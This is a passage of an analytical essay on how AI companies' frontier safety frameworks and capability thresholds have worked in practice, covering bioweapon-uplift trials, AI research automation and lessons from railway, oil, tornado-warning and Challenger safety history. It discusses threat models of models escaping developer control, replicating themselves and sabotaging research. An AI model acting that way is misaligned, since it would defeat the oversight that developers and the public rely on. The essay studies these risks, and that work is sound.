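OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether after deciding that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher defended the decision, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology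 worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them.

### What Google DeepMind says it learned

Google DeepMind has published less about its difficulties than either rival. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented version 2.0 as the result of work that included applying the framework to Gemini 2.0. The company now required a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for every model that reached a critical threshold for misuse. It said that all such capabilities deserved thorough treatment, but described no case in which the earlier process had fallen short.

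Seven months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) cited "lessons learned from implementing previous versions" without naming any, so readers have to infer them from the changes. Version 3.0 extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which suggests that Google had come to see its earlier focus on outside release as too narrow.

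Google made some changes that went in the opposite direction to its rivals'. Version 3.0 of its framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a lower tier of thresholds a year after OpenAI had dropped its lower tier. Google also raised its recommended security for misuse risks, including biological weapons, to cover insider threats, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its coverage of them.

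The changes to the tiers are compatible. OpenAI's lower levels triggered little, while Google's new ones trigger a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, so both companies may have learned that a level is useful only if it leads to action. Google and Anthropic's disagreement over insiders is harder to reconcile. Google argues that leaked weights could be highly damaging because some biological and chemical threats are so hard to defend against, while Anthropic considered much the same threat and decided that insiders with access mattered little. At least one of them probably has the risk wrong, unless their security or staffing differs in ways neither has described. Google may also accept a lower level of security if it judges that level adequate.

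In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team welcomed the framework's earlier triggers and stronger security but found its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. The framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Sorting the faults

| Company | What went wrong | Kind of fault | Who reported it |
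|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear test interval that favoured haste | Drafting | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | New autonomy tasks without a policy update | Drafting | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Missing elicitation techniques | Failure to comply | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Sixfold margin that nobody could test | Measurement | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Scope of insider protection | Disputed | Outside critics |
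| OpenAI | Low and Medium levels with little effect | Drafting | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Misleading test of safeguards | Measurement | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | No independent audits or fine-tuned tests | Alleged failure to comply | Outside critic |

Some of these cases could fit in more than one row. For example, Anthropic's late tests were also a small breach of a workable rule, since Anthropic ran them only three days late.

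The companies' own reports are most convincing about problems with measurement. Anthropic gained little credit by admitting that it could not establish its sixfold safety buffer, and its difficulty is consistent with what its rivals have published. Google's current framework mentions a safety buffer but gives no number, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has no explicit buffer.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how often companies broke their promises. Companies have a strong incentive to publish drafting or measurement faults, which give them a reason to rewrite their policies, but admitting a failure to comply only embarrasses them. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such a failure anyway, but it chose which shortfalls to report and judged their seriousness itself. The allegations against OpenAI came from outside the company.

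Google now reviews its adherence to its framework at least once a year. It reports the results to its own governance bodies but has not promised to publish them.

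## Were the first capability thresholds set in the right place?

A company can follow its framework exactly and gain little safety if the thresholds are in the wrong place. A threshold can be wrong in four ways. It can be too low, so that safeguards are required for a model that cannot yet do the harm in question, or too high, so that a model can do the harm before reaching it. It can describe the right danger in terms that no available test can assess. It can also measure the wrong thing, so that models cross it or stay below it for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

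A company should move a threshold that triggers at the wrong time, replace one that measures the wrong thing, and invest in better tests if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When a threshold can't be tested, its other faults are also hard to detect, because the company has to act on a guess and may not learn for years whether it acted too early or too late.

### Helping beginners make known weapons

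In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it offered "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create one. A model that helped only existing experts rated Medium. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold similarly covered models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use a CBRN weapon. Neither company put a number on "meaningfully" or "significantly".

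Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophic risk as devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". To apply either threshold, testers therefore have to compare what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with a search engine. Researchers call the difference uplift.

Anthropic measured uplift with a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists no such trial for the other six.

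The internet control group scored 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times. Opus 4 was below it, but the groups were too small to establish that it was safely below. Anthropic reported the score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, or two to three times the control group's score. All the participants made critical errors in their plans.

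In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but its policy required them for any model that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

OpenAI was in the same position two months later. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

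### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic used the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases in which tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not convincingly show that it was high either.

One such test asks multiple-choice questions, with images, about problems in a virology laboratory. Human experts score 22.1% on it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic kept under ASL-2, scored 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which it put under ASL-3, scored 48.3%. Every model in Anthropic's comparison beat the experts, so beating them no longer distinguishes the models that need stronger safeguards.

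Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it finds it hard to turn such scores into an estimate of danger, partly because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts also disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

A trial in a real laboratory can test the role of tacit knowledge directly. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a very small one that the company ran in 2024. Eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

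Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

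| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a weapons plan | 63% average score (Opus 4) | 25% average score |
| Laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 | Follow basic protocols | No advantage seen | Did surprisingly well |
| Large laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 | Finish all three core steps | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded |
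| Same trial, cell culture only | 153 | Keep human cells alive and growing | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded |

On the main measure, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI (four of 77) than without it (five of 76), but the numbers are tiny. The AI group did better elsewhere, finishing the cell culture task about six days sooner and leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to much more than a doubling.

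Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core steps. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. It would also need to be quick to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

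A larger and faster trial would not settle the matter. Even if researchers knew the figure was exactly 1.42, someone would still have to decide whether that amounts to "significant" help. Part of the ambiguity comes from the threshold's wording, which the companies could have made clearer in 2023 by stating what size of effect would count.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If so, the companies did not act too early. The laboratory trial by Hong's team does not refute this argument, because it studied different people. Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, whom the researchers paid by the hour and gave four hours of training in using AI. Their average results may not show what a rare attacker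 with a strong motive and months to spend could do. Some people do try to misuse the models. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The threshold for beginners seems to have identified the right danger, but its wording meant that no test could settle whether a model had reached it. It probably triggered safeguards somewhat early, since the models of mid-2025 seem to have given novices modest help at most. Being early did little harm, because Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and it now treats its much stronger models as having reached the equivalent threshold, CB-1. The extra time also let Anthropic learn that it was slower at fixing privately discovered jailbreaks than it had hoped.

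### Helping specialists make new weapons

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is newer, and the company has already reworded it twice. In March 2025, it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0, in February 2026, covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May 2026, the threshold has applied to models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

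Anthropic's evidence from February shows why the company found the older wording hard to apply. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. But when PhD-level experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous capability. Outside specialists who questioned the model found it useful for summarising papers and producing ideas quickly, but said it invented citations, was overconfident and rarely offered anything original. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most to such a team.

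That admission is a good reason to think the older wording measured the wrong thing. Any capable research assistant significantly helps a well-funded laboratory, and so does a good library. If a weapons programme is held back because it lacks one of a few hundred experts, the threshold should measure whether a model can supply that expertise. The new wording also compares each model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a new model would count as helping only if it beat the last one, so the threshold would rise with every release.

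The timing of the new wording is less reassuring, because Anthropic's models might well have crossed the February threshold, which used the words "significantly help". According to The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed how much Anthropic disclosed but considered the new wording narrower.

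The new threshold covers a narrower range of help from a model but a broader range of harm. In February, the weapon had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but now comparable damage is enough. Anthropic has also extended its biological safeguards to its latest models without declaring that any of them has crossed the threshold, so the rewording has had less practical effect than it might have. The remaining danger is that the threshold is now triggered too late. A model that can stand in for a leading specialist has already removed what Anthropic considers the main barrier, and a company that waits for proof of this has no safety margin left.

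### Surviving without human help

The early autonomy thresholds came from a worry that a model might escape its developer's control, earn money or steal computing power, and keep itself running. Anthropic called this autonomous replication and adaptation, and in 2023 made it a trigger for ASL-3.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the test that Anthropic applied to its Claude 3 models. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks in at least one attempt out of ten. IAPS objected that it was hard to say how much danger to society this represented. The figure was precise, but nobody had worked out why the threshold should be half of the tasks rather than a third or two-thirds.

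In October 2024, Anthropic changed this threshold so that reaching it would prompt further testing and faster preparation, but no new safeguards. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that models at the level it first had in mind did not need ASL-3.

By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 framework gave much the same danger its highest rating, Critical, which it reserved for a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI was describing the complete feat while Anthropic was testing for parts of it. Still, two companies writing within three months of each other rated this danger very differently, which suggests that both were guessing.

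Anthropic set its first autonomy threshold too low. Its 2023 benchmark was a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Current models regularly do longer software tasks, and they have not caused the catastrophe that Anthropic was trying to prevent. The threshold also led to poorly suited safeguards, since the weapons classifiers in ASL-3 would do little to stop a model from copying itself. The underlying risk is still a concern. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

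### Automating AI research

When Anthropic demoted autonomous replication, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It reasoned that a model able to do AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner, perhaps before the company could test for them.

In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High for autonomy if it could carry out open-ended machine learning tasks on a working codebase that were a significant step towards self-improvement, such as changing code to train a new model that edits code better. This threshold now looks far too early. The Next Web reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, but it is hard to think of a safeguard that lowers a model's skill at AI research without making it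 a worse programmer. If it had kept these rules, OpenAI would have had to stop releasing its best coding models or interpret the rules loosely.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, and the upper one covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Both are much closer to the real concern than a count of autonomy tasks, but a researcher's job is harder to test than a task with a correct answer.

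On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report later that month showed that the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, but the person who designed the set had chosen that cutoff by judgement.

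Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on supporting tools. None thought so. They found that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task alone and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. These are sensible reasons, and people who use a model every day may know more about its limits than any benchmark. But the respondents worked for Anthropic, whose obligations depended on their answers. Their impressions were also imprecise, since their estimates of how much the model had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

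METR reviewed this part of the risk report with access to some passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could reach this finding without showing that the risk was high.

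Two weeks after its admission, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the entry-level threshold. A new threshold partly replaced it, covering AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that can act with some independence. Staff could assess the old threshold only by opinion, but they can check most of the new one against records of how the company uses its models. In the same month, Anthropic judged that some of its models already met the new threshold, but argued that they were unlikely to commit serious sabotage.

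Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research and development twice in five months. The February text described AI that would "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic said that it meant the rate of progress.

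Anthropic's example shows how high this threshold is. Suppose that in a normal year AI developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, increasing effective computing power ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic also specified that AI research tools do not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress from other sources. For example, suppose the yearly gain would be only threefold without AI's help, but the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, in which AI improves AI at an ever-increasing rate, and that a steady overall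 pace gives no strong reason to expect one. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but following it makes the threshold more likely to be triggered late. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and measuring the current rate takes time. The policy does let the company act on an expected doubling, which helps if its forecasts are good. In August 2026, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and the company's clearest tests no longer detected improvements. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

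A company also meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would be unlikely to miss that, but by then it would be very late to start strengthening its security.

### How much does "cannot rule it out" make up for?

Anthropic's 2024 rule, which calls for stronger protection when a model's danger is in doubt, worked well for Opus 4. The planning trial could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it distinguished the model from Sonnet 4 clearly enough for Anthropic to strengthen protection only for Opus 4. The rule reduced the risk of acting too late but made it likely that the company would act somewhat too early, a burden it could manage.

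The rule works only if some test can still show that a model is below the threshold, and in biology most of the quick tests no longer can. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 protection to any model at least as capable overall as Opus 4, and keeps its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need that protection. This is a sensible use of money, but it means Anthropic no longer measures how much its best models would help a beginner, and it never ran the planning trial on Opus 4.6.

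The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as ruling something out. In 2025, Opus 4 scored below the company's line for weapons planning, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. In 2026, Opus 4.6 scored above the line for research ability, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, AI R&D-4. The second decision is partly defensible. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the model was unlikely to pursue harmful aims of its own, and it published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 regardless. Even so, the same rule allowed Anthropic to decide against what the score suggested in both cases.

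How much precaution a company will accept probably depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. ASL-3 meant classifiers and better security. Under the old policy, the safeguards for the highest thresholds could have meant a long pause, which created the pressure on risk assessment that Karnofsky described. A "cannot rule it out" trigger therefore makes up for poor measurement best when the safeguards are moderate, and is hardest to uphold when the stakes are highest.

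Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show to governments and rivals, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry. A cautious company has good reason to protect its own model when it can't show that the model is safe, but a rival can reply that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous either.

The rule matters less if testers can safely run the dangerous task itself. In cybersecurity, they can let a model attack real software inside a sealed network and see whether it gets in. That makes a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, which the company applied to its newest models in late 2026, easier to judge than any biological one. But one of the two routes to Critical in the 2023 draft was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which nobody could check in full.

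Anthropic's current policy replaces the old rule for automated research. It counts the threshold as crossed if the company determines that its models could replace its researchers, or that progress has doubled or soon will. The company doesn't have to be sure that AI caused the doubling, only that AI plausibly explains much of it. But uncertainty about whether progress has doubled now weighs against treating the threshold as crossed.

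## What happens in other dangerous industries when safety rules cannot be followed?

Frontier AI frameworks are about three years old, and the companies have applied most of their thresholds only a few times. Railways, oil platforms, nuclear plants and air forces have worked under written safety rules for decades, and safety scientists have studied what people in those industries do when a rule doesn't fit the job. Their findings are relevant to Karnofsky's claim that a badly fitting commitment does harm for as long as it remains in force.

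### Why workers break safety rules

The psychologist James Reason became interested in rule-breaking after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators at the Soviet nuclear plant had deliberately shut down one safety system after another to finish a test, which is a different kind of failure from pressing the wrong button. In 1998 Reason, Dianne Parker and Rebecca Lawton published a classification of the ways people behave towards rules. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason (2008) describes violations as departures from safety procedures that are usually deliberate but rarely malicious, since the person means to break the rule but not to cause an accident.

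A routine violation is rule-breaking that has become the normal way of working. People cut a corner because it takes less effort, and nobody around them objects. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks that walkers wear across a park when the planned paths are longer. An optimising violation serves a personal goal unrelated to the job, such as when a bored ship's officer steers close to another vessel to show off. A situational violation happens when the worker can't do the job in the conditions and time available without breaking the rule.

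Only a situational violation is good evidence that something other than the worker needs to change, and even then it may not be the rule. Reason's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, contrary to shipping regulations. The rule was sound, but the company had withheld the means of following it. Two officers had to supervise three widely separated operations, and the captain had no direct way to see whether the doors were shut. Management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. After the disaster, the fleet's other ferries got these lights for a few hundred pounds each.

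### The railway shunters

Shunters joined wagons into trains. British Rail's rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons had stopped before stepping in to connect the coupling. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach while the buffers, the sprung pads at the ends of the wagons, were fully extended. A shunter could connect it only at the moment the wagons met and squeezed the buffers together, so he already had to be standing between them.

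Reason writes that an unacceptable number of shunters died between the buffers each year in the last years before privatisation. He adds that breaking the rule need not be fatal by itself, but it put shunters where a small mistake, such as a misjudged step, could kill them.

Lawton's 1998 study of shunters in British freight yards listed the rules they broke, including the rule against standing between moving wagons, and matched them with possible reasons such as time pressure and heavy workload. The shunters mostly described their violations as well-meant attempts to get the work done. People have a motive to describe their own rule-breaking this way, so the survey is better evidence of how shunters saw the rules than of why they broke them. Supervisors encouraged that view when they praised quick work on ordinary days and punished the same shortcuts after an accident.

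A situational violation also tends to spread. People first break a rule because they have to, then find that the forbidden method is easier, and eventually use it without thinking. A shunter who learned to step between moving wagons when a coupling was short might start doing it for couplings of ordinary length too. So if people can't follow a rule in a few cases, they may stop following it in all the others, where it is workable and necessary.

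Reason's explanation of how such rules arise implies that regular revision can make rules unworkable. British Rail amended its rule book every six months. After an accident, the people in charge of the procedures usually forbid whatever action contributed to it. The list of permitted actions therefore shrinks as the technology matures, while the job may still require the same actions. Eventually the rules forbid something the work requires. Workers learn to expect this, and *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) names the belief that nobody can finish the job without bending the rules as one of the main reasons for violations. Rule-writing bodies still have good reason to add rules, because people are more likely to blame them for failing to prevent a new accident than for being too strict about an old one.

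### How common the problem is

Reason describes a survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England. They said they used written procedures heavily for jobs critical to safety or quality (80%), but much less for solving problems (30%) or maintenance (10%). More than half of the operators (56%) relied on "black books", private notes on how to do the job, which workers guard and pass on to newcomers. So did 51% of the managers, who were supposed to enforce the official procedures. Reason also writes that nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to procedures that were wrong, missing, out of date or impossible to apply.

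That last figure calls for caution, because investigators who look for a faulty procedure after an incident can usually find one. A study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform tried to separate the causes more directly. Researchers measured four factors: whether operators expected to break rules, how confident they were in their own skill, what opportunities they saw for a shortcut, and how well someone had planned the work. Together these accounted for 64% of the differences in how much the operators broke rules. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20%, and adding it to the first model raised the total only to 67%.

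The result is not decisive, because the first model had an advantage. Asking people whether they expect to break a rule is close to asking whether they break it. But the weak results for supervision and punishment still suggest that a company can't make up for an unworkable rule just by policing it harder.

Obeying a rule that doesn't fit the situation can also be deadly. When gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, the emergency procedure told the crew to gather in the accommodation area near the top, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who followed the procedure died. Some of the divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. According to Reason, whether it is safer to follow a rule or break it depends on how good the rule is and how well the person understands the danger. Someone deciding whether an AI threshold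 still makes sense has no evidence as visible as the fire was to the divers.

### Two views of what a procedure is

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two views of what rules are for. In the classical view, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance and write it down. The rule is a fixed limit on the worker's freedom, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the constructivist view, no written rule can cover the variety of real situations. Rules are local and changing, workers are the experts, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to each situation.

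Each view has a weakness. A company that holds the first will punish the shunter and leave the short couplings in place, while one that holds the second may let an experienced crew decide to skip a precaution whose purpose it has forgotten.

Hale and Borys (2013), in the second part of *Working to rule or working safely?*, tried to combine the two. They recommended that organisations make monitoring and adapting rules the centre of safety management, and that the people who follow the rules help write them and keep them up to date. These people would do so through regular discussion with their supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts. In the cycle that Hale, Borys and Adams describe in *Safety regulation*, managers watch how people use a rule, and when someone breaks it, they ask whether the fault lies in the rule or in the person. They enforce a good rule and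 redesign or scrap a bad one. Before writing a replacement, they ask whether better equipment would control the hazard without a rule. Then they test and approve the new rule, record it and train people to use it.

Under this scheme, a company can revise a rule only after working out why people were breaking it, and sometimes the right answer is to enforce the old rule. Hale and Borys synthesized the scheme from other people's findings and proposed it for field testing, so in 2013 it had not yet been tried.

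Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, describe what happens without such a cycle. They interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which safety, productivity, building expertise and obeying the rules conflicted. For example, requesting land for a training exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so the crews had learned to put everything the authorities needed on a single page. This workaround followed the rules, but some others did not. Crew members passed workarounds on informally, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had checked them for new risks or shared them with the rest of the air force.

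The researchers chose this squadron because it seemed good at inventing such solutions, and a dozen interviews aren't enough to establish whether the solutions were safe. But the study does show that when a poor rule stays in place, the organisation still departs from it privately, and nobody reviews the new way of working. This is the best argument from safety science for revising rules openly.

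Frequent revision also has a drawback. Hale and colleagues note evidence that firms are less likely to comply with a rule they expect to change. Their paper concerns government regulation. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre sympathetic to deregulation, commissioned it, so one would not expect it to emphasise the benefits of keeping rules fixed.

### False alarms

People can stop taking a rule seriously, even one they are all able to follow, if it keeps requiring them to respond to dangers that don't appear. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the laboratory, as he described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock and then called it off. When he warned them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

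It is harder to tell whether this effect leads to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares deaths and injuries from tornadoes since 1986 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. In 2008, three out of four National Weather Service tornado warnings were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the area and period the warning covered. Where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average area and a noticeably worse one, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

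These effects are large, but the study is a statistical comparison, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the two economists could not measure. The study supports Karnofsky's worry that a threshold which harmless models keep setting off will teach people to ignore the next alarm. But a higher threshold is not necessarily better. If the weather service issued fewer warnings, it would miss more storms or warn people later. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount, so the service could not expect to save lives just by warning less often.

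The weather service later made roughly that trade. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but because the forecasters' skill had not changed, they also missed more tornadoes and gave less notice of others. An AI developer that raises a threshold without improving its tests likewise accepts more missed dangers in return for fewer false alarms.

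Millions of people hear tornado warnings and learn from experience how often they are wrong, whereas a capability threshold triggers an alarm a few times a year at most, among specialists who know the reason for it. Those specialists may be less likely to ignore the alarm out of habit, but they have much more to gain from deciding it was false.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Everything so far favours revising rules that don't fit, but the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 is the most instructive counterexample. NASA had repeatedly revised its judgement of what was safe through its official procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs the history.

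The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. The designers had not intended hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn mark was a departure from the design.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint flexed slightly open when it should have closed tighter | Kept the design and relied on the second ring as a backup |
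| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten into a primary ring on the second shuttle flight | Worked out how much erosion a ring could stand, and flew on |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had flexed | Reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, then issued a waiver so that flights could continue |
| February 1984 | Erosion appeared again | Put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, and placed no limit on flights |
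| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and left soot behind them | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had failed, and gas had damaged the ring behind it | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before each later flight |

Vaughan describes a repeated sequence that she calls the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. When the shuttle returned safely, that became part of the evidence at the next review. The engineers presented their calculations and test results at the formal reviews NASA held before each flight, without hiding anything or skipping steps. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, but nobody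 compared the latest damage with the original expectation that there would be none.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected NASA's argument that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge hasn't fallen, but it has no safety factor, because its builders never meant the beam to crack.

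On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned of the cold forecast and recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the data, and one objected to getting a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for a break in the conference call, during which a senior manager told its vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. It was 36°F (2°C) at the launch site the next morning. A seal in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

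The engineers could have made a stronger case. The participants looked mainly at flights with damaged joints, one of which had been warm, so the link with cold seemed doubtful. The commission later compared all the earlier flights. All four that had launched below 65°F showed heat damage to the rings, against three of the 20 warmer ones. Over the years, reviewers had accepted each increase in damage because the previous flight had survived, but the engineers had to justify a tighter limit in one evening, with numbers that nobody had prepared.

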